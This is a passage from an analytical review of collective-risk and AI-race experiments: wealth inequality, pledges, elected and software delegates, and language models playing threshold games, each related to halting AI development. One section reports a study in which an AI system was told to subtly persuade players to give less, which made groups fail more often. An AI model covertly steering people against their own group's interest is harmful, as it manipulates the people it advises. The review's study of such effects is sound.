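If nobody paid any more, poor players would finish with €14 on average and rich players with €20. Under the first rule, poor players still finish with €14 while rich players finish with €26, so the whole benefit of cooperation goes to the rich. Under the second rule, everyone finishes with €20, so each poor player gains €6 and the rich gain nothing.

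If the rich follow the first rule and the poor follow the second, the fund reaches €102 and the group fails. Something like this happened in the unequal groups that failed. After the forced rounds, their rich members paid about €13 each and their poor members about €6, which brought the fund to €93 on average. In the successful groups, rich and poor players each paid about €20 over the whole game, so the rich had accepted the rule that favoured the poor.

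The students' opinions also followed their interests. In a questionnaire after the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more in the free rounds. Among rich players, 75% of those in successful groups agreed, compared with 53% in failing groups. But the players already knew whether their group had reached the threshold, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

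A halt to AI development could cause the same dispute. If everyone stopped today, the leading developers would keep their lead. Those behind may argue that the leaders created most of the danger and should give up more. Both sides could sincerely offer what they consider fair, and the offers might still not add up to enough.

Rich players in successful groups gave more from the start than those in groups that failed. In round four, the first free round, they gave an average of €3.17 each, compared with €2.06 in the failed groups. Over the first three free rounds, they gave €9.83 each, compared with €6.67. The three rich players in a successful group had therefore given about €9.50 more in total by round six, about a third of the amount by which failing groups missed the threshold. Tavoni and colleagues think the early money mattered mainly as a signal that the rich were willing to compensate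 the poor. This is plausible, but groups whose rich members were generous in round four probably had generous members in round ten too, so the early gifts may not have caused the success.

### Experiments in which inequality did no harm

A larger experiment, reported in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite pattern. It tested 510 students in Kiel and Rostock, again in groups of six that needed €120. If a group missed the threshold, there was a two in three chance that each player would lose three quarters of their remaining money, an average loss of 50% of that money. When all players started with €40, 8 of 21 groups succeeded. When three started with €48 and three with €32, 12 of 21 did.

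A gap of that size would also arise by chance about one time in three. Neither experiment rules out that wealth inequality makes no difference, so the two conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Waichman and colleagues also summarize two other experiments. Unequal groups were less successful than equal ones in a 2013 experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, and slightly more successful in a 2017 experiment by Brown and Kroll.

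| Experiment | Success with equal wealth | Success with unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |
| *Resource heterogeneity* | 100% | 100% |

The source of the inequality may explain why the first and fifth rows differ. Its size can't, because rich players had about one and a half times as much as poor ones in both experiments. In Magdeburg, everyone had watched the poor players pay €12 while the rich paid nothing, which gave the poor a grievance. The students in Kiel and Rostock started with different amounts and had no such history to argue about. Three quarters of their successful groups with unequal wealth divided the cost roughly in proportion to wealth.

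Waichman and colleagues offer another explanation for why equal groups did badly. When everyone has the same amount of money, anyone who pays less than €20 is clearly cheating, and the others may refuse to make up the difference. When players differ, nobody can be sure what each one owes, so people may forgive small shortfalls.

The last round gives this idea some support. Among the groups that could still reach the threshold at that point, 39 of the 43 with some kind of inequality did so, compared with eight of the 13 equal groups. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40, although this was one of many comparisons the researchers could have made.

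The strength of the common interest probably matters more than either explanation. Waichman and colleagues chose payoffs at which a group did no better on average by paying than by giving nothing. In an earlier pilot study, paying was clearly better, and nearly every group succeeded, whether its members were equal or not. At the Barcelona fair, where the risk was 90%, all 26 unequal groups reached the threshold, as the equal ones did. If AI developers faced a danger this obvious, differences in wealth might not stop them from acting, but would still affect who paid.

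### Who makes up the difference

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that poorer players in a Barcelona experiment contributed more than their share. The players in each unequal group started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. The paper compares three ideas of fairness: equal payments, payments in proportion to wealth, and payments that leave everyone with the same amount.

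| Starting money | Equal payments | Half of one's money | Equal final earnings | Average actual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 | €10 | €0 | about €14 |
| €60 | €20 | €30 | €40 | about €28 |

The poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. The richest began with three times as much as the poorest and finished with five to six times as much. Even so, paying was in the poorest players' interest, because they kept about €6 each and would have had €2 on average if nobody had paid.

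*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern online with 60 groups of four. Two players in each group started with £20 and two with £10, the group needed £30, and the risk was 50%. Poor players gave 62% of their money on average and rich players 48%. It made little difference whether players had earned their wealth in an arithmetic test, won it in a lottery or didn't know which.

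Before the game, Malthouse and colleagues asked participants how much rich and poor players ought to pay. The average answers were £7.50 for a rich player and £4.04 for a poor one, which would have raised about £23 per group, short of the £30 needed. About 42% of participants named amounts that added up to less than £30, although they had just answered a question about how much each player needed to give on average. Yet 48 of the 60 groups succeeded, because people gave more than they had called fair. Similarly, what AI developers say they owe may not reliably predict what they would do once they could see a shortfall.

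The contribution options may explain why poor players gave so much. In each round, every player could give nothing, £0.75 or £1.50, whatever their wealth. Someone who always chose the middle option would give £7.50, which is 75% of a poor player's money but 37.5% of a rich player's. In Barcelona too, rich and poor had the same maximum payment, and a player with €20 who always chose the middle option would have given everything. Waichman and colleagues let each player give up to a tenth of their own starting money each round, and their successful groups mostly paid in proportion to wealth. No experiment has varied the options alone to test this explanation. If it is right, the form of an agreement to halt AI could affect who bears the burden. A limit set as a percentage of each developer's computing power might divide the burden differently from a requirement that everyone give up the same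 amount.

The experiments also differ on whose generosity decides the outcome. In Malthouse and colleagues' experiment, it was mainly the generosity of the poor, who gave 68% of their money in successful groups and 40% in failing ones, while the rich gave 49% and 41%. In Waichman and colleagues' experiment, as in Magdeburg, it was the generosity of the rich. In their unequal groups, richer players paid clearly more in the first round when the group went on to succeed, whereas poorer players paid about the same whether it succeeded or failed. Perhaps the poor mattered more in the online game because its options required such large contributions from them that success depended on whether they were willing to make them.

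Rich players may also be more willing to help when a deadline is near. The 2011 experiment by Milinski and colleagues with a mid-game target also mixed rich and poor players. Groups that had not reached the €60 target by round five faced a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of their money. The rich paid more when the poor paid less, but only when the game included this target.

It is less clear that early losses help a group reach its final target. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups that faced avoidable losses along the way reached the target only as often as groups that did not. An early deadline might therefore persuade the strongest AI developers to do more at first without making an eventual halt more likely.

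### When some players have less to fear

Rivals may also differ in how much a catastrophe would hurt them. Waichman and colleagues gave all six players €40 but told three of them that a catastrophe would take 90% of their remaining money and the other three that it would take 60%. Self-interested players would pay up to €24 each if they faced the 90% loss and up to €16 each if they faced the 60% loss, so together the six would pay at most exactly €120.

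Fourteen of the 21 groups succeeded, the best result in the experiment. By the researchers' test, chance alone would produce so large a difference from the equal groups about 6% of the time. Because this was also the largest difference among six possible comparisons, it is weak evidence that unequal losses help, though it is better evidence that they don't do much harm.

Most of the successful groups divided the cost almost equally, although three members had less to lose. In the first round, half of the players gave exactly €2, the same proportion as in the equal groups, and nobody gave the amount that matched their own possible loss. Waichman and colleagues suggest that people who expect to prevent a disaster stop thinking about how badly it would have hurt them. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because governments will probably never agree on who would suffer most from a disaster.

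Most surprisingly, 13 of 22 groups succeeded when the poor players also stood to lose the larger share, although in theory these groups had to fail. A rich player had €48 and expected to lose 40% of it, and a poor player had €32 and expected to lose 60%, so neither would rationally pay more than €19.20. Six such players would raise at most €115.20, which was less than the target.

Waichman and colleagues report that in an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, groups did much worse when the rich faced a lower risk than the poor, compared with when the rich faced a higher risk or when only wealth differed. The rich contributed a smaller share of their money when their risk was lower. *Resource heterogeneity* adds that some rich players were reluctant to contribute even when their own risk was higher.

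Burton-Chellew and colleagues gave the rich a better chance of escaping a loss, whereas Waichman and colleagues gave everyone the same chance of catastrophe but let the rich keep more if it came. A good chance of losing nothing may be more tempting than knowing that any loss would be smaller. If so, a company that expects to be hurt less by an AI disaster may still cooperate, while one that thinks the disaster will probably happen to somebody else may not.

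Wealth can also buy protection. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse et al. (2026) studied games in which players could contribute to a public solution, pay for a private one or do nothing. They warn that when people can protect themselves, the group may fail to provide the public solution, even though it would be better for the group as a whole, and existing inequalities may grow. A state that trusted its own defences against rogue AI systems could likewise fail to support a shared solution, which would leave its poorer neighbours exposed.

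### Promises that help a group plan

The pledges in the Magdeburg experiment weren't binding, but players mostly kept them. Before the last three rounds, equal groups pledged €29.60 on average and then paid €30.00. Unequal groups pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80. But in the later chip game, few players kept their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain.

As in the chip game, the known threshold gave players who trusted the others a reason to keep their word. Players could also see every payment after each round, so a broken promise soon became obvious.

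In the unequal groups, the first pledges totalled €71 on average, €13 less than these groups needed. Players therefore had early warning of a shortfall and seven rounds to close it. Payments in these rounds averaged €72, close to the amount pledged. This doesn't show that each group kept its pledges, because the average combines successful groups that paid at least €84 with failing groups that paid only about €52.

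The players who fell furthest short of their pledges were the least likely to be in successful groups. Tavoni and colleagues estimate that an extra €10 of shortfall over the free rounds was associated with a 40-percentage-point lower chance of success. We can't conclude that broken promises caused all these failures, because a player who sees that the group is going to fail has good reason to stop paying.

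Even in this game, players can use talk to hide their intentions. A player might pledge €14 but pay only €10, hoping to keep the other €4 while somebody else covers the shortfall to save the group. Visible payments limit this tactic, but a player can still hold back in the last round, when nobody has time to respond.

An AI developer's pledge to slow down would be most useful if it stated an amount that others could add to their own and if rivals could regularly check whether the developer was keeping it. A general statement of concern would not give them an amount to add or a commitment to check.

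### Messages without promises

Communication can help even when players don't say what they plan to do. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) tested 351 students in Kunming, China, in groups of three, seven or 11. The risk was 50% and the fair share was half of each player's money. In some groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to pay more. They then saw only the majority's answer to each question.

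| Group size | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Three | just over 50% | over 90% |
| Seven | over 30% | about 60% |
| Eleven | about 10% | about 20% |

Each cell had only eight to 11 groups, so none of these comparisons is convincing alone. But messages helped at every group size, and Wang and colleagues found much the same in two repeats, one with 126 people from northern China and one with 112 people from 33 countries. The sharp fall with group size suggests that a halt would be easier to achieve if it needed only a few leading developers than if it needed every country.

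The messages mainly stopped people from giving up. When groups without messages fell behind, they often let the gap grow until they had no hope of closing it. Groups that could send messages began to catch up after falling behind, and even those that failed usually came close. Wang and colleagues sorted players by their payments and found that free riders paid little throughout, while more generous players increased their payments as the game went on. The messages seem to have worked by showing players who were willing to pay that others were still willing too.

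Players who keep contributing but narrowly miss the threshold end up worse off than if nobody had paid. Encouraging messages are therefore valuable only if they get enough groups over the threshold to make up for the extra money lost in groups that still fail.

Free riders could have used the questions to deceive by calling for larger payments and then letting others make them, but they tended to say they were satisfied with how things were going. One reason may be that a single answer rarely changed the majority, so lying achieved little. Rival AI companies speak under their own names and have more to gain from shaping one another's expectations, so their public optimism deserves less trust.

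Wang and colleagues also argue that a little unwarranted fear helped. About 61% of answers to the fifth question were "yes", although the risk was 50%. These answers are not good evidence that players overestimated the danger, because the question asked whether the group *could* lose everything if it failed, and the correct answer was yes for everyone.

### Advice from a persuasive AI

In all these experiments, the people who communicated were also the ones who had to contribute. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when players instead talk to an AI system meant to influence them. The 1,283 online participants played in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of six tokens per player or face an 80% chance of losing that round's remaining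 tokens.

Players in the control groups chose an amount. Players in the other groups chose an amount, then either saw a fixed message or chatted with the AI for at least 30 seconds, and could then change the amount. The researchers told the AI to subtly influence players to give either more or less. In some groups, it also adapted its arguments to the player's answers on a test of how much they cared about other people's earnings.

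| Influence on players | Mean tokens given | Rounds out of five in which groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Fixed message urging larger contributions | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI urging cooperation | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| AI urging cooperation, adapted to the player | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI urging selfishness | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| AI urging selfishness, adapted to the player | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The selfish AI lowered average giving by less than one token, but this moved the average from just above the threshold to just below it. Groups then failed about half the time or more. The fixed message made almost no difference, so a second chance to decide can't explain the AI's effect.

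Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish persuasion was stronger and lasted longer than cooperative persuasion. The cooperative AI's effect faded after the first rounds, while the selfish AI's continued throughout the game. This is worrying, but the comparison was uneven. The selfish AI typically suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving only one more. The control groups also succeeded three quarters of the time, which left little room for improvement. The cooperative AI prevented about 40% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred, and the selfish AI prevented between 30% and 50% of the successes. By this measure, the two were about equally powerful.

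The selfish AI's advice also matched a temptation players already felt. One participant reasoned that because the group had just beaten its target by a token, giving one token less might still be enough. This is sensible for one person, but the group falls short if several members think the same way. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was responsible when it fell.

Companies and governments deciding whether to halt AI development might consult AI systems built by a developer that wants to continue. The experiment gives some reason to worry about such advice, although it tested only the extreme case in which an AI with the same hidden aim advised every member of the group.

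## Experiments with elected representatives, software delegates and language models

In the experiments so far, players nearly always decided for themselves. Executives and officials would decide whether to halt AI on behalf of shareholders or citizens, and they might leave part of the decision to software. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which one person played for several. Voters tended to keep representatives who gave less than their share, and groups of representatives contributed less than groups of individuals.

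### Elected representatives

The 630 students all faced a 90% risk. In 15 groups, six people played the standard game for themselves. In another 15, 18 people played for themselves with a target of €360. In the last 15, 18 people formed six "countries" of three. One member of each country played with its combined €120 while the other two watched, and all three split what was left equally. Each group played three games. The computer chose the representatives at random for the first game, and the countries voted for their representatives before the second and third.

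| Who decided | Success in game 1 | Success in game 2 | Success in game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Six representatives of 18 people | 5 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In the first game, before anyone had voted, representatives gave less towards their target than the six individuals did, so voting can't explain the poor start. Chance would produce such a difference only about one time in 50. The difference in the number of successful groups, nine against five, is weaker evidence and would arise by chance about one time in four. Milinski and colleagues suggest that acting for others makes people more competitive.

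Elections then favoured selfish players, meaning those who gave less than their fair share. Representatives who were re-elected after the first game had given less than those who were voted out. Before each vote, members of most groups also wrote pledges that only their own country could see. Students who wrote selfish pledges cast 71% of their votes for candidates with selfish pledges, and students who wrote fair pledges cast 79% of theirs for candidates with fair ones. So voters mostly chose people who thought as they did, and were not deceived. Selfish representatives stayed selfish in 34 of the 42 cases in which their countries re-elected them.

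Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners. An extortioner gives less than the others on average, leaves them better off making up the shortfall than letting the group fail, and behaves this way in every game. Suppose one of six players always gives half of what the other five gave on average in the previous round. Ignoring the one-round delay, the group reaches €120 if the five give about €21.80 each and the extortioner gives €10.90. The five keep about €18.20 each, far more than the €4 they could expect if nobody gave anything, and the extortioner keeps €29.10. A country therefore gains by sending an extortioner if the other countries send representatives who will make up the shortfall.

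"Extortion" is a rather strong word for this. At a 90% risk, even a player who never gave anything would meet the definition, because the other five would do better to pay €24 each and keep €16 than to accept an expected €4. The risk gives them a reason to pay whether or not the selfish player responds to their contributions.

It is also unclear how much cooperation the extortioners caused. Milinski and colleagues report that fair players made up for selfish ones in 73 of the 135 games. Every game except one had at least one selfish player, so this is almost the same as saying that 74 groups reached their target. Fair players also gave more from one game to the next, while selfish players did not. This is better evidence, but it might only mean that people who had lost their money became more careful.

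Over the three games, groups of representatives reached the target 24 times out of 45, while groups of six individuals reached it 31 times and groups of 18 individuals 19 times. A few representatives may therefore do better than everyone negotiating together, even if the representatives are more selfish. For AI, the danger is that boards or voters replace a leader who offers to hold back with one who expects rivals to hold back.

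Elected leaders can contribute less than people acting for themselves, even when they don't face re-election. In *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) tested 224 students in Seoul. Each group of four players had to raise about 240 laboratory dollars. Some players decided for themselves, while others were delegates whom teams of three had elected for the whole experiment. Groups of delegates who decided away from their teammates gave about 17 dollars less than groups of people who played for themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When teammates sat behind the delegates and sent suggestions, groups gave about 51 dollars less. These delegates gave more weight to the lower of the two suggestions they received. An executive who consults a divided board may likewise give too much weight to the members who want to sacrifice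 least.

### Smaller units within a group

In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested whether small groups could each handle part of the problem. They put 396 students in groups of nine, each with a target of €180. Some groups were divided into three subgroups with targets of €60, and players in these groups received up to €8 each if their subgroup reached or came close to its target. The divided groups gave more than €180 on average, and more than undivided groups.

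This is better evidence that the refunds helped than that the division did. If a subgroup had raised €58, a player who gave another €2 increased their own refund by €4, so even a selfish player had reason to pay. In another version, without refunds, subgroups could fine one another. They did so about nine times per game, but contributions were no higher than in divided groups that could not impose fines. The fines also penalized members of the offending subgroup who had contributed fairly, and those members then gave less. Sanctions against a whole country for one reckless AI company could have the same problem.

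### Rules chosen in advance

A person can also hand the decision to a computer program that follows a fixed rule. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), using the standard game with a 90% risk. Some participants chose one of five programs before the game. Three of these gave the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units), one gave only if the others had given enough in the previous round, and one gave only if they had not given more than enough. Other participants set up a program themselves. Nobody could change a program once the game had begun.

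| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six ready-made programs | 13 of 15 |
| Six programs that participants set up | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that programs act as a commitment. People who decide round by round may stop giving when others disappoint them, or hold back at the end, hoping somebody else will pay. Choosing a rule in advance makes them think about the whole game and prevents them from changing course in anger. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in results may be due to chance. Groups using delegates succeeded in 20 of 23 cases and groups deciding for themselves in eight of 12, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

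Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people believed the humans had given more than the programs, although the programs had given very slightly more. Rivals who relied on software to carry out a halt might be quick to blame one another's software if the halt failed.

A larger experiment makes delegation look less helpful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested 460 people in groups of four at a 50% risk. In the first game, 37 of 44 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, but 42 of 71 did when they programmed delegates. The gap was largest when players could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round instead of 0, 2 or 4. With five options, 91% of groups succeeded without delegates and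 about half with them.

People who used delegates were no more selfish than people who played for themselves. Their programs contributed in more rounds and, with three options, contributed more in total. But the totals varied widely around the target, and when totals only average out to the target, about half of groups still fall short. People who played for themselves could watch the fund grow and adjust their contributions. Programs could react to the others and switch strategy once, but nobody could correct a badly chosen rule during the game.

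Delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. When Terrucha and colleagues gave participants an unannounced second game, those whose delegates had failed raised their contributions considerably, while groups that had failed without delegates tended to give less than groups that had succeeded. Only seven groups had failed without delegates, so the comparison is uncertain. People may see another player's poor program as a mistake but feel betrayed when that player makes a poor decision directly.

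### Why a badly chosen delegate can still be better

People sometimes choose a delegate program that doesn't do what they want. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better*, simulated populations to compare this error with the mistakes people make while playing. Players without a delegate could make a mistake in any round, while players with one could make mistakes only before the game, after which the program followed its rule perfectly.

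A single missed payment is enough to make a group aiming for exactly €120 fail. If each choice has a 1% chance of being a mistake, six people who play ten rounds make 60 choices and have a 45% chance of making at least one mistake. If they each pick a ready-made program instead, they make six choices and the chance is 6%. If they each fill in four settings, as in the model, they make 24 choices and the chance is 21%, though some wrong settings do no harm because they apply to situations that never arise.

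In the simulations, free riding also spread quickly when players made small mistakes during play, but more slowly when they made mistakes in choosing a delegate. Populations that picked ready-made programs succeeded more often than those that played directly as long as the error rate was below about 45%. For programs that players set up themselves, the limit was about 16%.

This result depends on treating human errors as random slips. People who played directly in the 2025 experiment were very good at hitting the target, presumably because they noticed shortfalls and corrected them. A rule for halting AI, such as stopping development when a safety test gives a certain result, would protect a company from last-minute temptation. But someone must choose the right test and result in advance, and the company needs a way to tighten the rule if it proves too weak.

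### Language models as players

Unlike these simple programs, a language model can read the rules and make a new decision each round. Huynh and colleagues, who also worked out the game's equilibria, ran 3,950 games with five models. They chose models that people might plausibly deploy in large numbers rather than the companies' most powerful ones. In one part of the study, six copies of the same model played the standard game at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%.

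| Model | Given per player at zero risk | Given per player at 10% and 90% risk, on average | Games that reached the target | Expected earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 5.0 |

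The best possible earnings average 25.5 units over these risks. Every model except Grok 4.20 gave roughly the fair share of 20 at every risk above zero. Grok 4.20 gave far more, and kept giving after its groups were safe. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when the risk was zero. Extreme caution could explain giving the fair share at a risk of 10%, but neither caution nor kindness can explain giving at zero, because there is nothing to prevent and the money helps nobody.

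The instructions were partly responsible, because they told the models that the group "must" reach its target and did not give each player a goal. Neutral wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then responded strongly to the size of the risk, giving about eight units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

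Three of the models usually gave the right answer when asked whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average, but their contributions still hardly changed with the risk. Failure to work out the odds was therefore not the whole problem. A model may correctly explain a danger and still fail to act on its explanation.

### Why success among copies proves little

At a 90% risk, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reach the target and hardly ever give more than they need to, but a program that gave two units every round, whatever the rules, would do just as well. Playing with copies also makes coordination easy, because a player with a fixed habit meets only others who share it. To find out whether a model responds to danger, researchers must vary the risk and see whether its behaviour changes. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict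 Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in a collective-risk game, but the risk was always 50%, so the game could not show whether the models responded to it.

Huynh and colleagues also ran 1,000 games in which one model played with five simple programs. The model made the most profitable choices in only 186 of these games, and in all 186 the best choice was to give the fair share. When the programs always gave nothing, the group could not succeed, yet every model gave something. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each gave another 11 or 12 units after the target was out of reach. Bad arithmetic may explain some of this, because the models had to add up the fund themselves.

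Most models responded to their partners' behavior but much less to the level of risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in giving, while the risk explained at most 5%. This combination is awkward for anyone who wants AI systems to help manage a shared danger.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never failed when it played with copies of itself, but when five copies played with one Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually gave its fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. The other five kept giving exactly two units each, so the fund typically ended at 118 instead of 120. Of all the failed mixed groups that included Qwen3-235B, 92% would have succeeded if it had given two units in the last round instead of nothing.

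Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could absorb the same shortfall because they gave more than they needed to. A joint halt would similarly be safer if it required somewhat more restraint than seemed necessary. But the models that gave more than their share earned less than their partners.

### Which delegates people would choose

If people copy whoever earns most, they may come to prefer selfish software, much as the students preferred selfish representatives. Huynh and colleagues simulated this imitation using the models' actual earnings. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave the least. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%, because a model that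 often caused its groups to fail earned less than models in other groups. AI rivals are more like the single group, since a global catastrophe would leave no unharmed group to imitate.

Larger groups had worse outcomes in a related simulation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write strategies that were either selfish or good for the group. In their version of the game, every player received two units in each round if at least half of the players contributed, and a player who didn't contribute kept one extra unit. Simulated users tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more.

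In groups of four, 18% of simulated users ended up using strategies meant to help the group, and total earnings were 57% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, 9% used such strategies, and total earnings were 23% of the way to the best result. Willis and colleagues found that the group-minded strategies often contributed when enough others were already doing so, which made them easy to exploit. The simulated users chose strategies only by their earnings, so real companies might choose differently. But a company that judged its AI negotiators by how much they won from rivals would select for selfishness in the same way.

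## Experiments in which holding back costs a player ground

The standard game doesn't reward players for getting ahead of those who hold back. Three other kinds of experiment more closely resemble the position of a developer that halts while its rivals may carry on. In the first, two players race each other. In the second, the least careful player's choice determines the whole group's result. In the third, people must leave part of a shared resource alone to keep it from collapsing.

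### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment with 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From round five onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

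Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. When a safe player faced an unsafe one, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player got 2.4.

Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not affect their rivals.

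The next table gives average earnings, in points, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these simple strategies is an assurance game. At 60%, a player should stay safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, but at 90% a likelihood of 3% is enough. We might therefore expect much safer play at 90%.

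The researchers predicted this too, and preregistered the comparison by recording their hypothesis before collecting the data. But after the first round, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels. The experiment could have missed a difference of five percentage points, but it would have detected a large shift towards safety. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

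One reason may be that a player needs very little unsafe development to beat a safe rival. A single unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win if both then stay safe. In a nine-round race where a player who is always unsafe faces a 90% risk of a setback, one unsafe move carries a risk of only 10% and raises the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99. Few players need to be unsafe in every round.

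Unsafe choices were more common, at 64%, when the maximum risk was 10%. The researchers added this condition after the first participants had behaved differently from what their model predicted. The mix of participants also differed, with South Africans making up 69% of the players at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant. So this is only weak evidence that people race less when the risk is higher, and it compares a game in which racing benefits both players with games in which it doesn't.

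### Copying a rival and catching up

Because the risk level explained so little, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Players tended to make unsafe choices after their opponents did, and there was some sign that players who were behind took more risks.

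The table gives estimates from three regressions, with standard errors in brackets. A positive estimate means that unsafe development was more likely. In the second and third, the effect of each factor could depend on the others, so the estimates for the opponent's move apply to players who had just been safe themselves, and those for the lead apply when both players had just been safe.

| Regression | Opponent was unsafe in the last round | Player is one step further ahead |
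|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.863 (0.123) | 0.106 (0.057) |
| Effects that depend on one another, adjusted for the player's first move | 0.607 (0.192) | −0.296 (0.149) |
| Preregistered model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs | 0.282 (0.148) | −0.286 (0.155) |

The first estimate means the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had been unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.0. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafely half the time would do so about 70% of the time. In the preregistered model, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the interval just includes no effect.

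Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs whose members acted unsafely throughout for reasons unrelated to each other's latest moves. But a pair can also act unsafely throughout because its members keep provoking each other, and the preregistered model would then underestimate the copying. Players probably did respond to each other, though it is unclear how strongly.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the first regression, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe development. In the other two, they were less likely to do so after both players had been safe, but both estimates are on the edge of statistical significance. After both players had been unsafe, the same two regressions associate a larger lead with more unsafe development. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so the leaders include many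 people who like taking risks, which makes the comparison difficult.

If rivals copy each other, a developer that cuts corners does harm beyond the danger of its own system, because it makes others more likely to cut corners. Restraint could spread in the same way. We can't tell from the experiment whether one developer's restraint would be enough to prompt restraint in others, since nobody assigned players to be safe or unsafe and then watched how their rivals reacted.

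The biggest difference between this race and a decision to halt AI is that players risked only their own earnings, and losing the race protected them from that risk. *Falling Behind* reports that the best strategy at a maximum of 90% is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy ends up half a step behind, and so wins no prize but faces no danger. A developer that loses an AI race to a reckless rival is still in danger if the rival's system can harm everyone.

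People might be more careful if a setback also hurt the other player, because many dislike harming others. Or they might be less careful, because staying safe would no longer protect them. The experiment doesn't test either possibility.

### When the least careful player sets the level

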